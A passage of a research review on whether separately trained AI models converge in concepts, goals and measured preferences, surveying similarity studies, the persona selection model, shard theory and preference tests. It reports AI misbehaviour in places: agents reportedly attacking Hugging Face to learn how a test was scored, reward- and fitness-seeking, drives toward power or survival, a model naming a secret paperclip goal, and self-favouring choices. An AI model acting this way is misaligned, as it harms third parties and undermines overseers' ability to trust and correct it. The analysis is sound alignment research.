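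However, their length requirement is strict. At the most lenient of three settings, a shared road whose length differs by 10% still counts as 0.91 of a full match, but at the middle setting, a 2% difference reduces the match to about 0.14. Models that fail this test could still have fairly similar distances.

Shi and colleagues also doubt that the road network measures much global structure. The shortest network always includes the road from each town to its nearest neighbour, and in the pairs of models they studied, these roads made up about 88% of the roads the two networks shared. The remaining overlap was greater than chance but did not clearly grow with model size. Agreement on near neighbours is therefore the best-supported result so far.

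Sorting things into categories also depends mostly on near neighbours. If a model treats a new case like the familiar cases closest to it, two models in which the case has similar neighbours will usually sort it the same way. They are less certain to agree on borderline cases and matters of degree, which depend on how near the case lies to each category.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) offers an explanation for why models match better on which inputs are neighbours than on the exact distances between them. The paper treats a representation as roughly a weighted sum of the input's attributes. Two models may both represent the tower, coast and night sky in a photo, but one may give more weight to the tower and the other to the sky. Photos that share many attributes will then be neighbours in both models, but the exact distances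 will differ. As evidence, the paper uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks representations down into a small number of active features. These features often matched better across models than the original representations did.

If the same holds for moral attributes, two models might share the concepts "dishonest" and "kind" and apply both to a white lie, but disagree on whether the lie was good because they weigh dishonesty and kindness differently.

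Bangachev and colleagues also found that language models and text-embedding models, which turn text into coordinates for uses such as search, agree more about common English words than about rare ones. Their results suggest that the noise in a word's representation falls with the square root of its frequency, so a word that is 100 times rarer would have about ten times the noise. If so, models should agree more about "good" and "harm" than about specialised moral terms such as "supererogatory", which describes acts that go beyond duty.

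### Untrained models agree even more

Shuffling the inputs shows how much agreement to expect from unrelated points, but not how much comes from learning. To measure that, Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared trained models with models of the same design whose parameters were still random.

Usama and Chang gave 14 language models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The average CKA score was 0.612 between two trained models and 0.864 between two untrained ones. They did not use the calibration of Gröger and colleagues, and 800 problems are few compared with the thousands of numbers in each representation, so the size of the representations probably inflated both scores. But size can't easily explain the whole result, because untrained models also shared more of their five nearest neighbours.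 Their overlap was 0.592, compared with 0.435 for trained models and about 0.006 expected by chance.

Usama and Chang attribute this to the models' shared design. Such networks combine information from the words in a text in broadly similar ways, even before training. Two problems that share many words will therefore probably get similar representations in almost any untrained model. Shuffling would not expose this kind of agreement, because the agreement depends on the inputs, though not on their meaning.

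A high similarity score isn't enough to show that two models have learned the same concept. Two untrained networks, which have no concept of unfairness or anything else, can resemble each other more closely than two trained models do. Usama and Chang conclude that training makes models less similar.

Two trained models might agree less overall than two untrained ones but more about a problem's meaning, if the untrained models agree mainly about its wording. Testing this requires inputs with the same meaning but different wording, such as translations. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space across different languages* (2025) compared three models trained separately on English, Chinese and French. The average correlation between their representations of sentences rose from 0.054 in the first layer to 0.154 in the later middle layers, then fell to 0.116 in the last.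 Shared vocabulary can hardly explain a match between English and Chinese, so the rise suggests some learned agreement about meaning, though not much.

Untrained models have also complicated comparisons with the human brain. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 studies that compared models' representations with brain scans. Several found that larger models match brain activity better, but in one study this advantage shrank or reversed when trained models were compared with untrained ones of the same size and design. López-Cardona and colleagues still think the evidence as a whole supports the Platonic hypothesis.

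### Similar inputs, different answers

Usama and Chang also found that the models agreed much more in their earlier layers than in their later ones. They divided each model at the first layer from which a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA score between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, and the gap was larger than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs of models. They compare this to vision in mammals, where different species process edges and shapes in similar ways but do very different things with what they see.

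The size of this drop is uncertain, since the same paper gives a score of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison. The score seems to depend heavily on how one divides the layers. Late layers also have to prepare an output in each model's own vocabulary of word fragments, so they could look different even when the models have computed the same answer.

Models' internal representations were more alike on problems that most of the models failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). Adding two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters did not change this pattern. In mathematics the pattern was reversed, with scores of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows only a few correct methods, so successful models have to use similar ones, while questions of science or common sense allow many. They proposed this explanation after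 seeing the results, and nobody has yet tested it independently. If it is right, convergence on moral questions would depend on how many different ways there are to answer them well.

In a further experiment, they trained a classifier on one model's representations to predict whether that model would answer correctly, and then applied it to another model. The classifier was right 66% of the time, slightly better than the 62.9% expected from always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the relevant information from a model, only 1.5% to 5.5% of its answers changed, depending on the set of problems. So models can share information that has little effect on what they do, and finding a concept in two models is not enough to show that it affects what either model does. The experiment could only detect information that a fairly simple classifier can read, however, and the models may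 use other information about the answer.

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) raise a more basic difficulty, which they take from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an animal's brain enters a certain state whenever the animal sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light. The correlation alone doesn't determine whether the state means "dog" and is sometimes wrong, or means "dog, or horse in poor light" and is always right. They favour theories on which the answer depends partly on how the rest of the system uses the state.

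Similarity scores have the same limitation. Two models might group cruel acts together because both have the concept of harm, or because both respond to upsetting language. An act's nearest neighbours in the representations could be identical in either case. To tell which, researchers would have to test the models on harm described in neutral words and on harmless events described in upsetting ones. They would then have to change the relevant internal state and see how the models' judgements change.

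### Moral concepts

Few studies compare how separately trained models represent moral concepts. The closest, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), examines three models from one developer, Ai2. It uses six categories (care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity) from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of what people base moral judgements on.

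For each category, Reblitz-Richardson took 40 pairs of similar sentences, with one sentence in each pair having moral content and the other being neutral. He then used a simple classifier, called a probe, to find the direction in the model's representation space that best separated the moral sentences from the neutral ones. As with utilities, the cosine of the angle between two directions measures how closely related they are.

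In the smallest model, the average cosine between the six moral directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral distinctions, such as past versus present tense. The model therefore seems to distinguish the moral categories while also encoding something they share. That could be morality or emotional charge, which Reblitz-Richardson did not control for. The probes were nearly perfect even in the earliest layers, which suggests that individual words were often enough to identify the moral content.

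A second model, with a different internal design, gave similar results. Its average cosine ranged from 0.22 to 0.29 across layers, compared with 0.22 to 0.27 in the first. In both models, care and sanctity grouped together most consistently. The six categories did not clearly divide in either model into the two groups that Moral Foundations Theory predicts, one about protecting individuals and the other about binding groups together. However, with only six categories, the test had little power to detect such a division.

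The study is some evidence that moral categories can have a similar layout in separately trained models. But these models came from the same laboratory, with comparable training data and the same way of splitting text into word fragments. Particular categories could also differ between the models even though the averages match. And the study did not test whether the models would classify the same new case as "unfair", which is what sharing the concept would mean in practice.

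Reblitz-Richardson also examined dilemmas in which two categories conflict. In one between care and authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more agony. The directions for care and authority together accounted for only a small part of the direction for dilemmas between them, and the average across all fifteen pairs of categories was about 12%. The models seem to encode the conflict as something partly separate from its two sides. But the probes only distinguished dilemmas from neutral text, so they don't show which side a model would favour, and two models could represent the nurse's dilemma identically but reach opposite verdicts.

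Two other results bear on moral concepts less directly. *Where meanings converge and diverge* (2026) compared how multilingual models represent 196 concepts in 81 languages. Social and cultural concepts varied less between languages than concepts of nature and motion did, even though everyone lives in the same physical world. In one model, the average dissimilarity was 0.922 for social and cultural concepts and 0.977 for nature and motion, where 0 would mean identical patterns. This counts against assuming that social concepts are always harder to share. However, both figures are high, many social concepts are not moral ones, and the study compared languages within each model, not different models. In a study that López-Cardona and colleagues review, further training language models on moral reasoning or on brain scans did not consistently make their representations more like those in human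 brains.

There is fairly good evidence that separately trained models group familiar things in broadly similar ways when the concepts are descriptive, and that more capable models agree more. It is less clear how much of this agreement comes from training and how far it extends to fine distinctions. There is little research comparing how models from different developers represent evaluative concepts such as "good", "harm" and "fairness". Such a study would need moral cases in varied wording, untrained models as a control, and some unusual cases on which human usage gives no clear answer. It would also have to compare the models' verdicts, since two models that sort acts into "kind" and "dishonest" in the same way may still rank those acts differently.

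## Does a learned concept become a goal?

Two AIs can have the same concept of honesty even if only one of them tries to be honest. Similarly, an egoist and an altruist both understand self-sacrifice and would identify much the same characters in a novel as selfish, but they act differently when a neighbour needs help. A con artist may understand trust better than his victims do, but he uses that understanding to exploit them. Whether two AIs with the same concepts also have the same goals depends on which of those concepts training turns into goals.

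### Knowing and wanting

*If Anyone Builds It* supports its example of the titanium-cube maker by arguing that minds with the same abilities can have different goals. A person who needed the money could work out how to make millions of cubes without caring about them. Another possible mind has the same abilities, but its calculations about cubes directly determine what it does. The argument applies equally to kindness. An AI that can predict what a kind person would do might do the same, or it might use the prediction to manipulate kind people.

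In some AI designs, the link between knowledge and action is easy to find. The essay *Orthogonality is expensive* describes a system with three separate parts: one predicts the consequences of a plan, another scores them, and a third picks the plan with the best score. An engineer could replace the scoring part to give the system a new goal without changing its knowledge. But working through plans at every step takes a lot of computing power, so many systems learn directly which actions lead to high scores. In those systems, knowledge and goals develop together. For example, a game-playing network that learns only from its score may learn only the parts of the game that affect the score.

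Language models are different again, because they learn most of their concepts in pretraining, before anyone rewards them for anything.

### An early start for human concepts

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that this order makes human-like goals more likely, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* written shortly before he started a job at the AI developer Anthropic. He accepts that a model can have the concepts "helpful", "harmless" and "honest" without being motivated by them. But he thinks that if a model learns these concepts early, its motivations can form around them as training continues. By contrast, evolution favoured ancestors who passed on their genes but couldn't make them want "inclusive genetic fitness", because nobody had that concept until quite recently.

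The argument's first premise is that models have human concepts at an early stage. The evidence is fairly good for descriptive concepts and weaker for moral ones. Carlsmith adds that researchers who look inside models often find representations people can recognise, but he warns of serious selection effects, since recognisable concepts are easier to find than alien ones.

The other premise, that having a concept early makes it more likely to become a goal, is harder to test. The comparison with evolution shows that a mind can't adopt a goal it has no concept for, but not that having the concept inclines a mind to adopt the goal. People now have the concept of genetic fitness, yet hardly anyone has made it their aim in life. Perhaps the concept came too late, which would fit Carlsmith's argument, or perhaps most concepts never become goals, no matter when they are learned.

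Pretraining also teaches a model the concepts of revenge, flattery and obedience as early as it teaches honesty. The argument is therefore stronger support for AIs having human-like goals than for their having good ones. It still matters for how misaligned AIs would relate to one another, because it implies that they would draw their goals from the same set of human concepts.

As further evidence, Carlsmith notes that fairly basic training methods have produced human-like behaviour that carries over, imperfectly, to unfamiliar situations. When models have misbehaved, they have mostly pursued recognisable aims, such as finishing a task, being harmless, or perhaps gaining power or surviving. He complains that people who count each strange failure as evidence that alignment is hard seldom count the successes as evidence that it is easy. Yet he thinks it quite plausible that we would find strange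 motivations in current models if we really understood them, and he finds some of their written reasoning creepy.

Good behaviour can't show whether a learned concept has become a model's goal, because different motives can produce the same behaviour. According to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, two models that act identically in training can act in radically different ways once people use them, depending on why they behaved well. Each way that training could produce a goal therefore needs examining separately.

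### A character learned from text

A model might get its goals from a character it portrays. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the current version of this idea, which they credit to many earlier writers. To continue a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference while David secretly wants the same job, a model has to track what each of them wants. Pretraining therefore teaches it to portray characters with many different goals. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes when it talks to users.

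On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Marks and colleagues compare this to raising a child. A child praised for bullying learns to be a bully, while one praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act. They also describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI called Pangolin replies in German. The training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so, but the model replied in German when told to respond as Pangolin.

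Studies of models' internals are consistent with this view. A model uses many of the same representations for the Assistant as for people and fictional characters, and in one study fewer than 1% of the identified features were specific to the post-trained model. Marks and colleagues warn that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

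The goal could then be anything that a character in the training data might want, including things that no real person wants. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, it wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training rewarded this, and think the model borrowed the goal from stories about AI. One prompted answer doesn't show that Claude wants to make paperclips. Bostrom used paperclip-making as an example of a goal unrelated to human concerns, and that example is now part of the human data. Two misaligned AIs that both took on the role of the paperclip maker would have the same goal.

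Different developers' assistants are likely to have somewhat similar characters, because most developers want a helpful, knowledgeable assistant and draw on the same stories and conversations. Newer models also learn from text about older chatbots. But developers can change which characters are available to a model. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. They see Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company hopes to create, partly as an attempt to add a new type of character. If other companies do the same with different documents, their models may become less alike.

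A character's goals may be impersonal or self-regarding. A kind character might want people to be well, whoever helps them, while one that believed people had mistreated it might want revenge. Some goals don't fit clearly into either category. Carlsmith describes an agent that refuses to lie now even if this will lead it to tell five lies later. Its rule is self-regarding in that it concerns the agent's own actions, but the rule gives two AIs that follow it nothing to compete for and no reason to make each other honest.

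Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short companion piece, says the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like. Marks and colleagues are less sure that the character accounts for everything the model does. A model trained to keep users talking might learn to switch to whichever character holds their attention. It would then steer towards longer conversations even though none of its characters wanted them.

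They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a task the model prefers and one it avoids. The model had to predict the user's next word, not write the Assistant's reply. In one example, it predicted the side of the coin that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. The pretrained version typically gave the two sides about equal chances. Post-training had therefore affected more than the Assistant's lines, perhaps because the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes or because the model has preferences of its own.

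The persona view could also become less accurate. Networks trained from scratch by reinforcement learning alone can learn to play chess and Go extremely well without imitating any human character. Marks and colleagues expect that far more post-training would give models more opportunity to develop goals this way, although they did not notice their view becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew greatly.

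### The concept that best predicts reward

Reward could also strengthen a single concept's influence on decisions, without selecting a whole character. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's *shard theory*, a proposed account of human values, describes how this might happen. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. After enough of these events, the person has a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in situations involving friends.

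In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner applies the same idea to AI. Rewarding a robot for picking up rubbish strengthens the parts of it that recognise rubbish, look for it and put it away. A language model starts with far more concepts than such a robot, so reward has more to strengthen. If thinking about what would help the user leads to good answers, training may make helping the user a goal.

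Whether human values develop in this way is uncertain. A later essay, *Shard Theory*, compares the theory with research in psychology and neuroscience. It finds that the theory's emphasis on context has parallels in known forms of learning such as conditioning, but that the theory neglects top-down influences, which may make values less tied to particular situations. If two AIs' goals are active only in certain contexts, the AIs might agree while writing software and disagree while managing money.

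Wentworth considers a more hopeful case in *Alignment By Default* (2020). Suppose a model has already formed a simple concept of human values while learning to make predictions. If developers then train it on imperfect feedback about what people want, the easiest way to score well may be to use that concept. This requires feedback that is accurate enough to point to human values, with errors too irregular for the model to learn.

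Suppose raters choose the worse of two answers 10% of the time. If their mistakes are random, a model can do no better than always picking the better answer, which matches the raters 90% of the time. But if every mistake comes from preferring the more flattering answer, a model that learns what raters approve of can match them every time. Training then favours "what the rater will approve of" over "what is good".

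Wentworth put the chance that a broad class of predictive systems would develop a simple representation of human values at about 70%. If they did, he gave a 10 to 20% chance that training would then make it the system's goal, and he put the chance of both steps working in the short term at about 10%. He made these estimates before today's chatbots existed, and they concern whether an AI would end up with the right values. The chance that two AIs adopt the same concept as a goal could be much higher, since they could both adopt the same wrong one. Raters at different companies probably share many weaknesses, including a liking for flattery.

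Such a goal might be impersonal, such as "users get good advice", or it might refer to the AI itself, such as "users approve of my answers". Shard theory's own example is closer to the second kind, because a person whose values were shaped by their friends' smiles comes to care more about their own friendships than about friendship in general.

### Reward, scores and selection

A model might instead come to want the reward itself. Turner's essay argues that AIs trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake, because reward changes the system much as a chisel changes stone. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on LessWrong, reports that the writer Gwern disagrees and thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

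Turner's claim is harder to defend for language models. People have written a great deal about rewards and about AIs that cheat to get them, so a model trained on that writing has the concept of reward before its reinforcement learning begins. If thinking about how to earn reward helps the model earn it, then by Turner's own reasoning, training will strengthen that way of thinking.

Simplicity is another reason to think an AI might come to want reward. An AI that wanted to cure diseases might try to score well so that it would be kept in use and could cure diseases later. An AI that wanted reward would not need that reasoning. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that the same considerations favour several similar goals, which it collectively calls *fitness-seeking*. Suppose developers reward a coding model for passing tests and keep the version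 with the highest reward. Passing the tests, getting the reward and being the version that developers keep almost always go together in training, so training alone may not determine which of them the model comes to want.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an inquiry by Redwood Research and the evaluation organisation METR, reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test was scored. That would fit either a desire for a high score or a desire to complete the task by any means available. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (Redwood Research, 2026) describes the misalignment of current models as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking.

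Models from different developers could easily share this kind of goal, since reinforcement learning is a standard part of post-training. But each AI would usually want a high score only for itself, so it would gain nothing from another AI's high score. The models might also want different things, such as passing automatic tests at one company and winning the approval of human raters at another.

### Means that become ends

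Something useful as a means can become a goal in its own right. A person may start saving for retirement and end up a miser. With AI, this could happen when developers reward the wrong thing. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine that Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She might enjoy vegetables, or she might dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that can't tell which is true might keep serving her food she dislikes when she would much prefer a healthier ice cream.

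They use an abstract example with three states to show that even a small mistake of this kind can have severe effects. In a concrete version, an AI might manage Alice's time. She loves concerts, but tickets go on sale only once every 100 days on average. When they do, she has to spend a day in a queue, which loses her 1 point, and the next day's concert is worth 100. Each cycle lasts about 102 days and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 a day.

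Now suppose the AI has noticed that Alice always joins the queue and has wrongly given queueing a score of 5. By its scores, going to concerts earns 105 points every 102 days, or about 1.03 a day, while staying in the queue earns 5 a day. The AI therefore keeps Alice in the queue for good and never takes her to a concert, even though it scores a concert twenty times as high as queueing. The true value of this is −1 a day, the worst result possible.

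Marklund and colleagues also prove that a common method of learning rewards from people's choices can make this mistake. When people choose a step partly for what it leads to, the method scores each situation on its expected future benefits, as if people enjoyed the situation itself. The proof assumes a particular model of human choice and unlimited data, and the researchers expect the mistake to be less clear-cut in practice. The proof also concerns the scoring rule that an AI learns from, and a trained model might end up with a different goal.

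Goals that arise this way would be about things people commonly pursue for the sake of something else, such as money, exam results or healthy food. AIs from different developers might well make the same mistakes, since they learn from similar choices. Many of the resulting goals would be impersonal. For example, an AI that wanted people to eat vegetables would not care who served the vegetables.

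Something an AI first pursues as a means could also become a goal in itself. If having more computing power or staying in operation helps a model with many of its training tasks, training might strengthen its pursuit of these things until it pursues them whatever the task. Carlsmith mentions an intrinsic drive towards power or survival as one possible explanation of some models' misbehaviour. Because such means are useful for almost any goal, AIs from different developers could acquire the same drives even if their training tasks had little in common. But each AI would mostly want computing power and survival for itself.

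### Goals that no human has

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares expect training to produce goals unlike any human concept. Carlsmith summarises their view as saying that an AI will end up with a messy collection of strange drives that happened to produce well-rewarded behaviour in training, and that lead to disaster once the AI becomes more powerful or meets new situations. *If Anyone Builds It* illustrates the idea with a conversation between two intelligent birds. One thinks that humour came from a peculiar evolutionary history that few other species would share, whereas love and friendship might arise in many. She is less optimistic about machines, because people would build them by a process very different from evolution.

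Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI with a huge mix of preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always want more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that they assume the AI will have such a mix. An AI that cared only about some odd version of reward would have a single strange goal.

A more general reply is that an AI can only pursue a goal it can represent, and language models represent the world largely in concepts they learned from people. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* similarly argues that models trained this way are good at pursuing any goal a human might plausibly have. If so, an AI could have bad goals that are still recognizably human.

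This reply has two weaknesses. First, post-training adds some new representations, and much more reinforcement learning could add many more. Second, a system can steer towards something without having a concept of it. Marks and colleagues give the example of a model that switches characters to keep users talking, and this switching could rely on simple pattern-matching.

Familiar concepts can also combine into unfamiliar goals. A child could understand every part of "As many blue doors as possible, each opened once by a grateful person", but nobody wants it. Suppose two AIs share 1,000 concepts, and each has a goal made from three concepts picked at random from that set. There are about 166 million possible combinations, and the chance that the two goals share at least one concept is about 0.9%. So if the AIs had only their concepts in common, their goals would be almost as unrelated as the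 usual picture suggests.

The selection isn't random, though, because a character's traits tend to go together and reward favours concepts that matter for the training tasks. If only 20 of the 1,000 concepts were likely to become part of a goal, the chance that the two goals had at least one in common would rise to about 40%. Even then, the AIs might give the shared concept different weights or combine it with other things, and the chance that both goals contained the same three concepts would still be less than one in a thousand.

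Yudkowsky and Soares call AI preferences strange compared with ours, but different AIs' strange preferences could still resemble each other. If the strangeness came from something developers share, such as similar mistakes in scoring or a general tendency of gradient descent, their AIs could end up with the same inhuman goal. If it came from accidents of a single training run, even two copies of one design might have different goals. Researchers could distinguish these cases by training the same model several times from different random starting points and comparing the resulting preferences.

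## Do the measured preferences of today's models agree?

Researchers can't yet read a model's goals directly, so they ask models to choose between things and look for patterns in the choices. On most of these tests, models from different developers make similar choices. But the amount of agreement varies widely between tests, and the choices may not reflect goals at all.

### Forced choices among 500 outcomes

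In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked each model which state it would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers presented each pair in both orders because the order can affect the answer.

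They then looked for a utility function that would explain each model's choices. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ[ (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ]

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given number. If a parrot has an average utility of 1 and a kayak has 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. The researchers inferred the utilities from the observed choices.

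A utility function explained the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models chose in circles (preferring x to y, y to z and z to x) in fewer than 1% of the triples that the researchers sampled.

Mazeika and colleagues then compared every pair of models by the cosine similarity of their utilities, which equals their correlation if the utilities average zero. The similarity rose substantially with the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and this held across different model families.

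Part of this rise could come from less noisy measurement. Suppose two models' underlying preferences have a correlation of 0.8, but random answering accounts for 60% of the variation in each model's fitted utilities. The measured correlation would be 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32. If random answering accounted for 5%, the measured correlation would be 0.76. The models would seem to have converged even though their underlying preferences were equally similar in both cases. Larger models do answer more consistently, so reduced noise probably explains some of the measured convergence.

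The list also mixes outcomes that affect the model itself with outcomes that don't. If two models give a high score to "You receive a pet parrot", the comparison counts this as agreement, although each model has chosen a parrot for itself. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. A second model that made the same choices would be favouring its own wellbeing rather than GPT-4o's.

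### Near-perfect agreement on ten values

The highest agreement so far comes from Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They collected 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice on subjects such as careers, money and relationships. The language models GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 then wrote possible actions for each post. Each action expressed one of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, stimulation, benevolence, achievement and power. For someone with a job offer abroad, for example, staying might express security and going might express stimulation.

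Huang and colleagues turned these actions into 15,000 questions with four options each. They asked ten models, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones, and counted how often each model chose each value. For every pair of models, the correlation between their ten counts was between 0.99 and 1.00. Among 47 people who answered some of the questions, the correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

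However, the comparison makes people look more varied than they are, because each person answered only about 110 questions, while most of the models answered all 15,000 in five different wordings. Someone who tends to choose security 10% of the time would choose it about 11 times in 110 questions, give or take 3. If a person's underlying percentages for the ten values typically differ from their average by 5 points, this noise alone would reduce the correlation between two people with identical values to about 0.75, but it hardly affects the models. Even so, noise of this size would almost never produce a correlation of −0.79, so people probably do differ much more than the models.

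The answer options may also push everyone towards the same totals. Huang and colleagues averaged the 47 people's totals and found a correlation of 0.99 with the models' average. Perhaps the models learned from so many people that they give the advice an average person would. Or perhaps the options that express power are usually worse advice than those that express benevolence, so any sensible respondent avoids them. The totals would then reflect the options more than the respondents' values.

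*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) avoided part of this problem by using dilemmas whose options came from the Reddit posts themselves, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o labelled the value behind each option. Across 5,728 dilemmas, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash all tended to favour exploration and growth over benevolence and connection. This is only weak support for shared preferences, because three models leaning at random would all lean the same way on a single comparison a quarter of the time.

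### Agreement on individual dilemmas

Two models can have the same totals and still disagree about individual people. For example, one might recommend security to Ann and benevolence to Ben, while the other does the reverse.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compared models' advice on each of 2,262 dilemmas, which can show whether the models agree case by case. The dilemmas tested traits such as empathy and assertiveness, and each had two opposing actions. Ten people chose an action for each dilemma. The models gave advice in their own words, with instructions to commit to one action, and another model identified which action they had recommended.

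The researchers then took one answer from each of ten models from different families. Even on dilemmas where people split evenly, an average of at least 83% of the models' answers favoured the same action. Ten coin tosses would give an average of about 62%, because chance usually produces a small majority. When a single model was asked about one of these dilemmas 20 times, it gave its more common answer about 91% of the time. Switching to another developer's model therefore changes the advice only somewhat more often than asking the same model again.

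This is better evidence of agreement than Huang and colleagues' correlations, since it doesn't depend on totals. It also shows that the agreement is incomplete, because on average one or two models in ten give different advice.

### A narrow cluster with large gaps inside it

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, also used Schwartz's ten values, but measured distances between models instead of correlations. They asked 106 models 150,000 questions each and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. They describe the advanced models as a tight cluster outside the range of human values. Most models were further from their closest country than the two most different countries were from each other.

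Some of the distances are hard to reconcile with a tight cluster, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro lies 1.505 units from the human average and Claude Opus 4.6 lies 0.608 units from it, so the two must be at least 0.897 units apart. That is more than the average distance between two people, which Zhang and colleagues give as 0.527. The models look tightly clustered partly because the map squeezes ten dimensions into two, which can distort distances badly.

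Models from the same developer often look more alike. Zhang and colleagues list six GPT models individually, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. All six lie between 0.95 and 1.14 units from the human average and rank stimulation first. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks universalism (concern for all people and for nature) first, and Claude Opus 4.6 ranks achievement first. The two Claude models in the list also gave much more variable answers than the GPT models.

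Correlation misses some of these differences because it ignores how strongly a model holds its values overall. But the models' highest-ranked values also differ, so strength can't explain the whole gap between the two studies. Zhang and colleagues also used a survey instead of requests for advice. Models that agree almost perfectly on one test of values may not do so on another.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

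In all of these tests, the model's choice has no consequences for it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead offered 20 models from ten providers a choice between two tasks and made each model carry out the one it chose.

In one experiment, 20 models chose which of two questions to answer. The questions came in ten types, including explanations of concepts, relationship advice and ethical judgments. The median correlation between two models' rankings of these types was 0.79. Most models liked explaining concepts, and all of them disliked making ethical judgments and recommending products.

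In another experiment, the models chose between work tasks from nine sectors of the economy. They tended to prefer professional and technical work and avoid real estate, but the correlation between two models' rankings was typically only 0.5 to 0.6, and for some pairs it was near zero or slightly below. With only nine sectors, even two random rankings typically have a correlation about 0.35 above or below zero, so the result for any one pair is weak evidence. But random rankings would average to zero across all 190 pairs, so the overall agreement is unlikely to be chance.

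The models also shared some tastes that their developers had no obvious reason to instil. When offered a shorter and a longer version of a task, they chose the shorter one more often if the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than if it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. They also tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome.

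Wang and colleagues also let the models write about anything they liked, then created questions to prompt similar writing. Nearly every model preferred these questions to the types that people had asked. A labelling model classified 336 of the 400 free essays as contemplative, and the most common themes were memory and attention. The models' choices differed more when they had free time with a web browser and a computer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, GPT 5.4 read astronomy news, and some weaker models got confused by the tools and soon stopped.

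Two models that write similar essays may therefore do quite different things when they can act. A model's preferences about tasks also concern its own work, so two models that both dislike sorting words would each be content to leave the sorting to the other.

### Do models work harder for what they prefer?

If a model's measured preferences were goals, one might expect the model to try harder when success would bring about something it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models. They first measured each model's preferences among policies and among lives saved in different countries, religions and animal species. The fitted utilities predicted about 94% of the choices that the researchers had held back for testing.

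They then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Other language models, which were not told what the sponsor had promised, judged which piece of work was better.

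Work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is no better than chance. When the researchers added a direct instruction to make an effort, the work won 76.8% of the time. Telling a model that it was a "world-class" writer or translator, rather than a "skilled" one, also helped, with a win rate of 61.2%. So the models weren't already doing their best, and the judges could recognise better work.

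A person can prefer one charity to another and still work equally hard for both. Similarly, if the models regarded both outcomes as good, they might have no reason to work less hard for the one they liked less. But Zhou and Ackerman also report that a highly preferred outcome produced no better work than no outcome at all, which is harder to explain this way.

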